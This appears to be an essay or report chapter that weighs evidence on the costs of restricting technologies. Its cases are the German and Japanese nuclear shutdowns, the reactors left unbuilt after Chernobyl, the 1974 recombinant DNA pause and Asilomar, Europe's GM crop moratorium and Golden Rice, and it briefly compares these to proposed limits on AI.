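In the United States, regret over the decline of nuclear power has led the government to order changes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, up to the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. The order requires the NRC to decide on an application for a new reactor within 18 months and to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk and the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") standard for exposure. The administration wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, and technology companies want the power for AI data centres. The order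 is based on the view that over-regulation caused the long decline. Its timing fits equally well with the rival explanation, that demand for electricity stopped growing, because the government turned back to nuclear power when demand began to grow again.

Energy prices prompted German leaders to criticize the country's nuclear phase-out. Chancellor Friedrich Merz told a chamber of commerce in Dessau on 15 January 2026 that it had been a serious strategic mistake. According to *Germany's Chancellor Merz says the nuclear phaseout was a "huge mistake"* (2026), from the Spanish nuclear industry association Foro Nuclear, he argued that Germany lacked generating capacity and would need permanent subsidies to keep electricity affordable. Katherina Reiche, the economy and energy minister, called the phase-out a "huge mistake" at a conference in Houston while the war with Iran was driving up fuel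 prices.

The same war prompted the best-known statement. On 10 March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a nuclear summit near Paris that Europe had made a "strategic mistake" in turning away from nuclear power. The speech came as the war entered its second week, according to Daily Sabah's *Turning away from nuclear energy was 'strategic mistake': EU chief* (2026), and she said the crisis had exposed Europe's dependence on imported fuel. The nuclear share of European electricity had fallen from a third in 1990 to about 15 per cent, which she called a choice. Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026) adds that she had supported closing the German plants as a minister under Merkel.

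Some governments have gone beyond words. Belgium's parliament repealed its own phase-out law in May 2025, after several years of worry about energy supplies.

These statements are good evidence that many leaders now regret the closures. They are weaker evidence that the decisions were unreasonable at the time, because the speakers were judging a 2011 choice by 2026 fuel prices, after two wars had disrupted oil and gas supplies. The regret isn't unanimous. Carsten Schneider, Germany's Social Democratic environment minister, replied to von der Leyen that a technology that still needs state support after three-quarters of a century does not deserve more. Markus Krebber, head of the electricity company RWE, said that a private company could not justify investing in the small reactors von der Leyen wants to promote.

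Chancellor Merz has not tried to undo the decision. The Christian Democrats campaigned in 2025 on plans to restart some reactors, but gave them up to form a coalition with the Social Democrats. The far-right Alternative for Germany would vote for a return to nuclear power, but Merz refuses to work with it. He therefore calls the exit "irreversible". Nuclear engineers and campaigners reply that some of the plants could still be repaired more cheaply than new ones could be built, if their owners stop dismantling them. RWE blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in October 2025.

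## What it cost to close reactors or leave them unbuilt

Economists who have measured the effects of the German closures attribute most of the cost to air pollution from the coal plants that ran in place of the reactors. The leaders who called the closures a mistake in 2026 talked mostly about fuel prices and dependence on imports.

### Germany after 2011

The Fukushima disaster changed German politics but not the price of coal, the demand for electricity or the condition of German reactors, so the closures that followed are a good natural experiment. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) studies the ten reactors, out of seventeen, that Germany shut between 2011 and 2017.

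The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, weather and similar data. They ran it with the reactors closed and again with the reactors open, and took the difference as the effect of the policy. A simple comparison of before and after would have been misleading, because Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity in the same years. One weakness is that hourly records for individual plants covered only 2015 to 2017, so the researchers had to infer how the power system would have run with all its reactors from years when at least eight had already closed.

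They estimated that the closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and brown coal made up some of the rest. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36.3 million tonnes a year, or 13 per cent, and wholesale electricity prices by 3.9 per cent. The extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In money, the annual costs were:

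| Item | Billions of 2017 US dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 a tonne of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| More expensive generation and imports | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Saving on accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 12.2 |

The total depends heavily on the value assigned to a life, which Jarvis and colleagues set at $7.9 million. At about $3 million, one of the lowest figures available for Germany, the total falls to $6.4 billion. If the value stays at $7.9 million but the closures sped up investment in renewables, the total falls to $10.4 billion.

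The estimate of 1,100 deaths is uncertain. It is based on the emissions that power plants reported. When the researchers instead used readings from pollution monitors near the plants, they put the annual cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion, about half the estimate based on reported emissions. They consider the two results consistent and prefer the higher one because it covers more pollutants.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year in the journal version of their paper, which kept the draft's title. The $12 billion often cited in public debate comes from that superseded draft. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) reports that in the newer data, which ran to 2019, coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

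The working paper also asked how likely a disaster on the scale of Fukushima would have to be for the closures to pay off:

break-even probability = (annual cost × years) / cost of one accident

If closing the reactors cost $12 billion a year for 21 years and an accident would cost $750 billion, the break-even probability of an accident over that period is about one in three. A study that the researchers cite implies an even chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so its estimated chance of an accident over the 21 years was between 0.4 and 1 per cent. Even at the lowest published cost, €3 billion a year, the break-even probability is about 8 per cent if euros and dollars are treated as equal, still well above the estimated risk.

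### Disagreement about the extra coal

Other estimates of the German death toll differ much more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint with figures up to 2023, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of avoidable carbon dioxide emissions. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet and the Anthropocene Institute, estimates 24,500 deaths and 950 million tonnes up to March 2026.

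The later end date explains only part of the gap. Both sets of figures imply about 25 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the 2020 working paper's figures imply 30. The researchers therefore roughly agree on how deadly the extra smoke was but disagree on how much extra coal Germany burned because of the closures.

Núñez-Mujica and colleagues assume that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost electricity until 2023. They also measure the loss against nuclear output in 2010, as if every reactor would have kept running into 2026. But the plan that the Social Democrats and Greens negotiated would have closed them all by about 2022. Their total is a fair attempt to estimate the cost of ever deciding to leave nuclear power, but it overstates the cost of Merkel's 2011 decision.

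### Moving ten terawatt-hours

A small calculation shows how much the replacement fuel matters. Suppose a country gives up 10 TWh of nuclear electricity a year, roughly the output of one large reactor, and generates the same amount another way:

extra deaths a year = 10 × (deaths per TWh of the replacement − deaths per TWh of nuclear power)

The statistics site Our World in Data publishes widely used death rates for energy sources, covering air pollution and accidents. Its rates for coal and gas come from a 2007 review by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson. Its rate for nuclear power is 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima.

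| Replacement | Deaths per TWh | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 246 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 28 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Solar | 0.02 | −0.1 |

The German results are a rough check on the coal figure. Jarvis and colleagues attribute about 80 per cent of the extra deaths to hard coal, which comes to around 31 deaths per TWh.

The near-zero results for wind and solar hold only if the country builds them because it closed the reactor. If it would have built them anyway, they could have replaced coal instead, so closing the reactor keeps that coal burning. *Nuclear and Coal Power Generation Phaseouts Redistribute U.S. Air Quality* simulates a year without nuclear power on the existing American grid, and coal, gas and oil plants generate more to replace the lost power.

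### Birth weight in Tennessee, cold weather in Japan

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, shut its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear stations for several years starting in 1985, during the stricter regulation that followed Three Mile Island. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, used the shutdown to study the health of newborns. Coal plants replaced almost all the lost electricity, but some raised their output much more than others, so Severnini could compare the areas around them.

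The Paradise plant in Kentucky took on almost a quarter of the increase. Particle pollution around it rose by 27 per cent in 18 months, according to a news report on climatechange.ie. Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns* reported that birth weight fell by 5.4 per cent in the most polluted counties. Birth weight did not change near plants that kept their output steady, according to Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*. That comparison makes coal smoke a much more likely cause than a region-wide trend. But the strongest effect was found around a single plant, and the results do not show whether the two nuclear stations were safe enough to keep running.

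Japan's nuclear shutdown after Fukushima also harmed people by raising electricity prices, as imported fossil fuels replaced nuclear power. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident. The accident deaths in this comparison were from the evacuation, since nobody had been recorded as dying directly from the accident, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*.

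The comparison between deaths from cold and deaths from the accident made headlines, but it does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake. Closing other stations could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened, so the deaths from cold should be weighed against the future accidents that the shutdown might have prevented. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), still includes the finding about cold weather but no longer includes the comparison. Any deaths from dirtier air would be in addition to those caused by higher electricity prices.

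### Reactors that nobody built after Chernobyl

Researchers can see which plants replace a closed reactor, but to measure the cost of unbuilt reactors they must first estimate how many would have been built. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) tried to do this for the whole world by comparing the growth in operating reactors before and after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 in the 34 countries that had ever had a nuclear plant. Growth fell sharply, mainly in democracies.

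In their simplest comparison, the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after Chernobyl. Over 34 countries and 38 years, that comes to:

0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors

They then used satellite data from after 2000 to estimate how much the air cleared in the nearest city when a nuclear plant opened, and converted the improvement into about 816,000 years of life per plant. Multiplying the two figures gives 318 million lost years of life. A later abstract, in the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025), gives a higher total of 380 million.

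Makarin and colleagues warn that their estimate "should not be interpreted literally", and there are good reasons to take the warning seriously:

- When they adjust for national income, the fall in growth is 0.683 reactors a year. The same multiplication then gives about 880 missing reactors, twice the number operating in the world today.
- They measured cleaner air per power station but multiplied it by a number of reactors, and many stations have several.
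- Reactors take years to build. American utilities had cancelled everything they ordered after 1973, so the US fleet would have stopped growing around 1990 even without Chernobyl. The paper nonetheless assigns 173 of the missing reactors to the United States, by extending the earlier trend.

Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats the Chernobyl accident as only one factor in nuclear power's decline.

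### Fossil-fuel money

The same paper has better evidence that fossil-fuel companies took advantage of the accident. Makarin and colleagues matched these companies' donations to votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, members of Congress became less likely to vote for nuclear power when they received more of this money, which had not been the case before. The shift was largest in close votes and on bills that directly affected nuclear development.

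Fossil-fuel companies also raised their donations relative to other firms, by about 40 per cent in the election cycle of the accident and 49 per cent over the following decade. Both estimates are statistically weak, and firms that were already donating showed no clear increase. The rise after Fukushima was larger, at about 145 per cent.

Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before Chernobyl published more anti-nuclear articles after it, although the companies did not buy more advertising. In Britain, MPs sponsored by mining unions gave about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months, compared with other MPs. They did not start talking more about hospitals or clean water, which suggests that they were defending coal rather than public health. These MPs had another motive, because the miners had just lost a long strike against a government that saw nuclear power as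 a way to depend less on miners.

None of this proves that money changed votes. Companies may have given to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power, and comparing each politician with their own earlier record does not rule that out. The pattern does fit elite lobbying, though the case is unusual in this debate because the small group with money was a rival industry protecting its sales. Its donations also seem to have gained influence only after an accident had frightened the public. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), found that the slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves.

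### Estimates that assume a larger industry

The largest estimates in the debate come from hypothetical comparisons rather than natural experiments. Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution. They estimated how many people would have died if fossil fuels had produced the electricity that reactors generated. The result measures the benefit of the reactors that countries built. Estimating the deaths caused by restrictions would also require an assumption about how many more reactors countries would have built without them.

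Estimates of deaths prevented span a very wide range, even for existing reactors. For Canada, Policy Options' *Nuclear power saves lives* (2013) gives a central estimate of 66,000 and a range of 16,000 to 264,000, or about a quarter to four times the central estimate. With the same margin of error, the 246 deaths in the coal example above could be from about 60 to 1,000. World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear* identifies the death rates as the main source of uncertainty, partly because some coal plants pollute three times as much as the average used. For the period up to 2050, Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power would prevent between 420,000 and 7.04 million deaths, depending on which fuel it replaces (abstract reproduced in Daily Kos' *James E Hansen Nuclear power has prevented 1.8 million deaths*).

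Peter Lang, an Australian researcher, supplied the missing assumption about growth in *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's* (2017). He argued that without the disruption, nuclear power could now cost about a tenth of what it does, and could have prevented up to 10 million deaths and 164 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1980 and 2015.

The calculation relies on a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles. With a learning rate L, the cost after n doublings is:

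starting cost × (1 − L)^n

Lang (2016), in *Nuclear power learning rates*, estimated that American reactor costs fell by 23 per cent with each doubling of cumulative capacity until about 1970. Five doublings at that rate would cut the cost to 27 per cent of its starting level, while five at a rate of 10 per cent would cut it only to 59 per cent. Lang assumed that both the early learning rate and the early pace of construction would have continued for decades.

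Both assumptions are doubtful. Part of the apparent learning may only reflect manufacturers selling early reactors at a loss, and many of the extra plants would have had no customers after demand slowed in the 1970s. Lang's estimate is best read as an upper limit on the harm a restriction could have done, and it assumes conditions that had partly ended before the worst of the regulation began.

### Accidents, waste and weapons

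Jarvis and colleagues valued accident risk and waste together at $3 for each megawatt-hour of nuclear electricity. Raising that to $30, far above the usual estimates, increases the benefit of the closures from $0.2 billion to $2 billion a year, still well below the cost. But an average may not capture what people fear about a rare disaster. A cautious government could reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid one, though Germany's would have had to be extremely cautious to justify the closures. Closing a reactor also does not remove the waste it has already produced.

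Makarin and colleagues did not estimate the risk of meltdowns because they are too rare, but they found that democracies kept old reactors running longer when they stopped building new ones, and that older reactors have more accidents. Blocking new plants may therefore have left fewer but more dangerous reactors.

None of these estimates includes the cost of the spread of nuclear weapons. That omission matters little for Germany, which already had the reactors and the expertise, but much more for a world with several hundred extra reactors, some of them in countries that had never handled nuclear fuel. However, data that end in 2019 also leave out a benefit of nuclear power, because they miss the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when more domestic electricity would have been especially valuable.

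### Closing plants and not building them

The evidence is clearest against closing reactors that still work, because their owners have already paid to build them and researchers can observe what replaces their electricity. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping all seventeen German reactors running longer would have required about €8.5 billion of investment. By comparison, the projected cost of two new reactors in the US state of Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion.

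The criticism of Germany rests partly on what was known at the time. The 2007 review had already given death rates for coal, but *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports that the government made no cost-benefit assessment before its 2011 decision. Closure is still sometimes justified. A reactor may be unsafe, and closing it does much less harm where clean power can replace it without leaving coal plants running elsewhere.

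The case against leaving reactors unbuilt is weaker than the case against closing them. Some unbuilt reactors would have replaced coal and saved many lives, but others would have replaced gas or stood idle, and the money might have done more good elsewhere. Most proposed limits on AI resemble leaving reactors unbuilt, because they would stop developers from building new systems but leave existing ones in use. The harm from these limits would depend on what the unbuilt systems could have done, which is much harder to measure than pollution from a coal plant.

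## Genetic engineering: a short pause by scientists and a long block in Europe

In July 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off some of their own experiments, and the pause lasted about seven months. In the late 1990s European governments stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops, and most European farmers still do not grow any. Different groups pushed for the two restrictions and different people bore the burden, though people often treat the episodes as a single precedent.

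### The 1974 letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. Worry about it began with an experiment planned by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his student Janet Mertz. They intended to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) recounts that in June 1971 a young researcher, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to urge him not to do the experiment. Berg was indignant but dropped the plan.

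By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much simpler way to join DNA and copy it in bacteria. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists then kept phoning Berg for materials, and when he questioned them he found that they hadn't considered the dangers of their planned experiments.

On 26 July 1974, Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published an open letter in *Science* asking scientists to defer two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For a wider group of experiments, which put animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only for careful thought. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments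 of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, also called for an international meeting early the next year. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the letter, had suggested the meeting, partly to keep the delay short.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists everywhere complied with the request, although nobody could enforce it. It helped that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the work, and that most American projects depended on money from one agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

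### Who was at Asilomar

The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975, a month before the treaty against biological weapons came into effect. About 150 scientists from 16 countries attended, most of them American men, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists.

The Boston chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had no representative at the Asilomar meeting but sent an open letter arguing that the public should take part in decisions about the research. Scheffler (2025) adds in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that nobody at the meeting proposed giving the communities around the laboratories a role in managing the risk.

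The agenda was also narrow. Participants discussed how to stop dangerous organisms from escaping by accident. The organisers treated deliberate misuse as outside the meeting's scope, as Cernea Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*.

After three days the scientists still could not agree on which experiments were dangerous. On the last night the lawyers explained that researchers could be personally liable for an accident. One of them, Alex Capron, told the audience that weighing risks against benefits was a social decision they were not competent to make. The organisers stayed up writing a proposal that sorted experiments into four levels of risk, with stricter containment at each level, and nearly everyone accepted it in the morning. Fear of the courts helped to produce the agreement, although accounts of Asilomar usually present it as self-regulation.

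### Research rules and the fight in Congress

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They combined physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice (P1) to airlocks and showers on exit (P4), with biological containment, meaning the use of weakened bacteria. At the middle level of biological containment, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so the expected number of survivors from a spill would still be:

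1,000,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10,000

Weakened bacteria were therefore an addition to sealed rooms and could not replace them.

Stricter demands soon came from outside science. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents to study the question. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and recommended letting the work go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. Cambridge then became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA. The National Library of Medicine's statement that no federal, state or local proposal became law is therefore wrong about local law.

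Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created an 11-member national commission, drawn mostly from outside the field, to license laboratories. Many researchers had at first asked Congress for uniform national rules, as Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, but they turned against Kennedy's bill. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 delegates at a leading scientific conference signed a letter opposing it in June 1977. In a letter that the archive dates to about 9 June, the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg warned the Senate of a threat to scientific freedom (Lederberg 1977).

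Harvard's lobbyists pressed the House of Representatives for a clause that would let federal rules override stricter local ones such as Cambridge's. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the chairman of a House subcommittee asked one of the lobbyists to write a new bill. *Playing to Win*, another article from the time, quotes a congressional aide who called a later version "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". Some professors who favoured public oversight kept quiet. The Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reports that the biologist Ursula Goodenough dropped out of the controversy because of the pressure.

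Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill in the autumn of 1977, and no federal law followed. The campaign against the bill was a clear case of elite lobbying, and it aimed to prevent a restriction. Its effect is uncertain, because the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the failure of the bills to divisions within Congress. Some members wanted penalties, while others trusted the scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments.

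Meanwhile the fears were fading. By early 1978 Berg counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of that year, moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern in January 1980, and made the rules voluntary in 1981.

### Regret, and the view from 2025

Watson regretted the pause almost at once. He called himself a "jackass" for signing the letter, and later compared the episode to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. Berg was more guarded. When asked on television in March 1977 whether he would do it again, he said he did not know, but that it had been right at the time. Around then he also told a senator that the aftermath had been nightmarish.

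They complained mostly about politics, because mayors, activists and legislators had taken up a technical worry that they had raised among themselves. Berg had doubts during the years when Congress might have passed a strict law. Once that threat had gone, he became proud of Asilomar, though he conceded that he and his colleagues had "bungled things". David Baltimore, another signatory, believes that things would have gone much worse without the pause. The same people judged the same decision differently within a few years, while the evidence about the hazard moved steadily in one direction, which is a reason to check when someone expressed regret before counting it as evidence.

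Historians and scientists revisited the 1975 meeting on its fiftieth anniversary and did not agree on a verdict. Luis Campos, a historian and the lead organiser of an anniversary summit in February 2025, described three competing memories of the meeting: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of good science, and an elitist attempt to avoid outside control. More than 300 people attended the summit, including social scientists, artists and a group of younger researchers. Inf'OGM, a French outlet critical of GM crops, reports that the attendees produced no joint statement.

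Several reassessments shifted attention from the hazard to who had the power to decide. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) finds the legacy of Asilomar more in its approach to scientific self-regulation than in any particular rule. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), an essay on the blog Making Science Public, describes the scientists as performing responsibility in public before anyone could impose it on them. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that a European organisation of molecular biologists helped shape the guidelines on both sides of the ocean, so the usual story of a few Americans is incomplete. Even the critical article *Money and murder* grants that American laboratories still follow the safety protocols agreed at the meeting.

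Scheffler argues that strict local rules helped the biotechnology industry. Around Boston, ninety communities had passed their own regulations by 2024, and the area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Companies valued towns that had already settled their rules, because investors could predict what the authorities would allow. In 1982, a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company had to answer to city officials, but the industry around it kept growing. However, Boston also had Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which would have attracted companies under almost any rules. The history therefore shows only that regulation did not drive the industry away, not that regulation built it.

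### How Europe turned against GM crops

Nobody in Europe planned a pause of this kind. In March 1996, after years of saying beef was safe, the British government admitted that BSE, a brain disease of cattle, had probably infected people. That autumn the first American shipments of GM soya reached European ports, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. GM crops had harmed no one, but the same kind of officials and experts who had vouched for beef were now vouching for them.

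Between 1996 and 1999, support for GM food among people who had a view fell from about two-thirds to just under half in Britain, and from about half to a fifth in Greece, according to *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2002* (Gaskell, Allum and Stares, 2003), a report on the European Union's regular opinion surveys. British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

The EU approved its last GM crops of the decade in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until the EU had new rules on labelling and tracing. Together they had enough votes to do so, which created a de facto moratorium.

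Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had campaigned on the issue for years with small professional staffs. They also had some allies in office, since Green parties had joined the governments of France in 1997 and Germany in 1998. This much resembles elite lobbying, but the campaigners' influence depended on public opinion, because ministers and supermarkets were responding to what voters and shoppers thought. Harrison estimates that protest contributed 30 to 50 percentage points.

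The industry had far more money than its opponents. Monsanto, the American company behind the GM soya, ran an advertising campaign in British newspapers in 1998, but public support kept falling. As with nuclear power in Germany, the side with the better-paid lobbyists lost to a popular movement, so the European crop moratorium is a poor example of what happens when a small elite gets its way.

### The trade dispute and the current rules

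The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed its approval procedures by operating a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003. It also found that six member countries had banned particular GM products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe, so its ruling is not a scientific verdict on the moratorium. It also left the EU's approval system in place.

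By then the EU had resumed approvals, starting with a GM sweetcorn for import in May 2004, but farmers' planting changed little. Member states voting on a new crop seldom reach the required majority for or against it. Since 2015 a separate law has also let each country ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half have done so. EU farmers grow about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, nearly all of it one insect-resistant maize in Spain and Portugal, compared with more than 70 million hectares in the United States. However, European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soya.

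The EU has since loosened its rules for newer methods such as gene editing, which can make small changes at a chosen place in a plant's own DNA. Older GM crops are usually transgenic, meaning they carry genes from a species they could not breed with. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GM law covered the newer methods too, but the Commission later concluded that the law did not suit them.

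The new rules passed on 17 June 2026. They came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and until then edited plants remain under the old GM law, according to the European Commission. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides the plants into two categories:

- Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. After officials have verified this, GM law no longer applies to them.
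- Category 2 covers edited plants with more complex changes, which stay under GM law.

Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change.

A coalition of 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the vote (ISAAA, *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation*, 2026). Opponents complained that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders" (EUbusiness, *New GMOs*, 2026).

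The text of the reform does not amount to an admission that the moratorium was a mistake. European lawmakers exempted a newer technology from the restriction but kept transgenic crops under the old law, and according to the preamble, nothing indicates that the requirements for those crops need to change. The two traits that the EU kept out of category 1, herbicide tolerance and insect resistance, are also the ones that most GM farmers elsewhere have adopted.

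### What GM crops did for the farmers who grew them

The standard estimate of the benefits comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014), which combined 147 studies of GM soya, maize and cotton from around the world. On average, yields rose by 22 per cent, pesticide use fell by 37 per cent and farmers' profits rose by 68 per cent.

The profit figure looks too large beside the yield figure, but simple arithmetic accounts for most of the difference. Suppose a farmer sells a crop for $100 and spends $67 on growing it, which leaves $33. If the yield rises by 22 per cent and costs by 3 per cent, which is about the average change in costs that Klümper and Qaim found, then:

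profit = $122 − $69 = $53

That is an increase of about 60 per cent. When a farmer's margins are thin, a moderately better harvest raises profit by a large percentage.

The averages also combine two main traits with very different effects. Insect-resistant crops raised yields by about 25 per cent and cut the quantity of pesticide used by about 42 per cent. Herbicide-tolerant crops raised yields by about 9 per cent and did not significantly reduce pesticide use. Yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones, where farmers already controlled pests well by other means.

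It is tempting to multiply Europe's harvest by 22 per cent and call the result the cost of the moratorium. Several things make that invalid. Cotton, which accounts for many of the best results, grows in only a few parts of Europe. The farmers who adopt a new seed tend to be those with the worst pests, or the most skilful ones, and many of the underlying studies compare them with neighbours who differ in other ways. Pests also vary by region. If corn borers did serious damage on a fifth of Europe's maize, and resistant seed raised yields there by 10 per cent, the average gain across all maize would be:

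0.2 × 10 per cent = 2 per cent

These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a large effect shrinks outside the places that need it.

Prices complicate the estimate further. When farmers in the Americas grow more soya, the world price falls, and Europeans who buy it as animal feed pay less without growing it themselves. European farmers would also have had to sell GM food at a discount to shoppers who did not want it. But yield studies miss the crops that companies never developed because they had given up on the European market, and that loss could be larger than the rest.

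Some of the harm probably fell outside Europe. Robert Paarlberg, a political scientist, argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European attitudes, aid and trade discouraged African governments from approving GM crops. If the pattern in the meta-analysis holds in Africa, farmers there had more to gain than European farmers. A full account of the European moratorium would include them, but I know of no estimate that does so convincingly.

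### Golden Rice

The most emotive figure in the debate concerns Golden Rice, a crop with little relevance to European farming. The rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in countries where poor families live mainly on rice.

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that the delay had cost India about 1.4 million healthy life years over a decade. Their main aim was to infer how costly the government must have thought approval would be. They used a real-option model, which counts the option value of waiting. In simplified form, a government approves the rice when:

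annual benefit > h × perceived annual cost

The factor h is greater than 1 because approval is hard to undo and waiting may bring new information. India had not approved the rice, so the model implies that the perceived cost was at least the benefit divided by h, or about $199 million a year. Wesseler and Zilberman interpret this amount as a measure of the opposition's power.

The reading depends on treating Golden Rice as available from about 2000, when its inventors announced the first version. That version contained very little beta-carotene, and a much richer one followed only in 2005. Breeders then had to move the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to plant. In *Disembedding grain* (2017), Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued that breeding problems, including disappointing yields in Philippine trials, explained the delay better than activism did. Each year in which the rice was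 not ready reduces the loss that opponents could have caused by roughly 140,000 life years.

The estimate of lives saved also rests on assumptions about how many families would eat the rice and how much beta-carotene would survive storage and cooking. The model counts any delay as a perceived cost, whatever caused it, so it cannot distinguish a government that feared protesters from one that had no finished product to approve. The figure of 1.4 million is best treated as the loss from not having a working Golden Rice in India, and the opposition caused some unknown part of that loss.

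The Philippines is a clearer case, because regulators there did approve the rice for commercial planting, in July 2021. The farmers' network Masipag and Greenpeace Southeast Asia petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2022, the Inquirer reports, and on 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals ruled in their favour. The ruling revoked the permit, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety. The Court of Appeals modified its decision in August 2024, and the institute then asked the Supreme Court to reverse it (PhilRice). As of December 2025, the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the suspension remained in place, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

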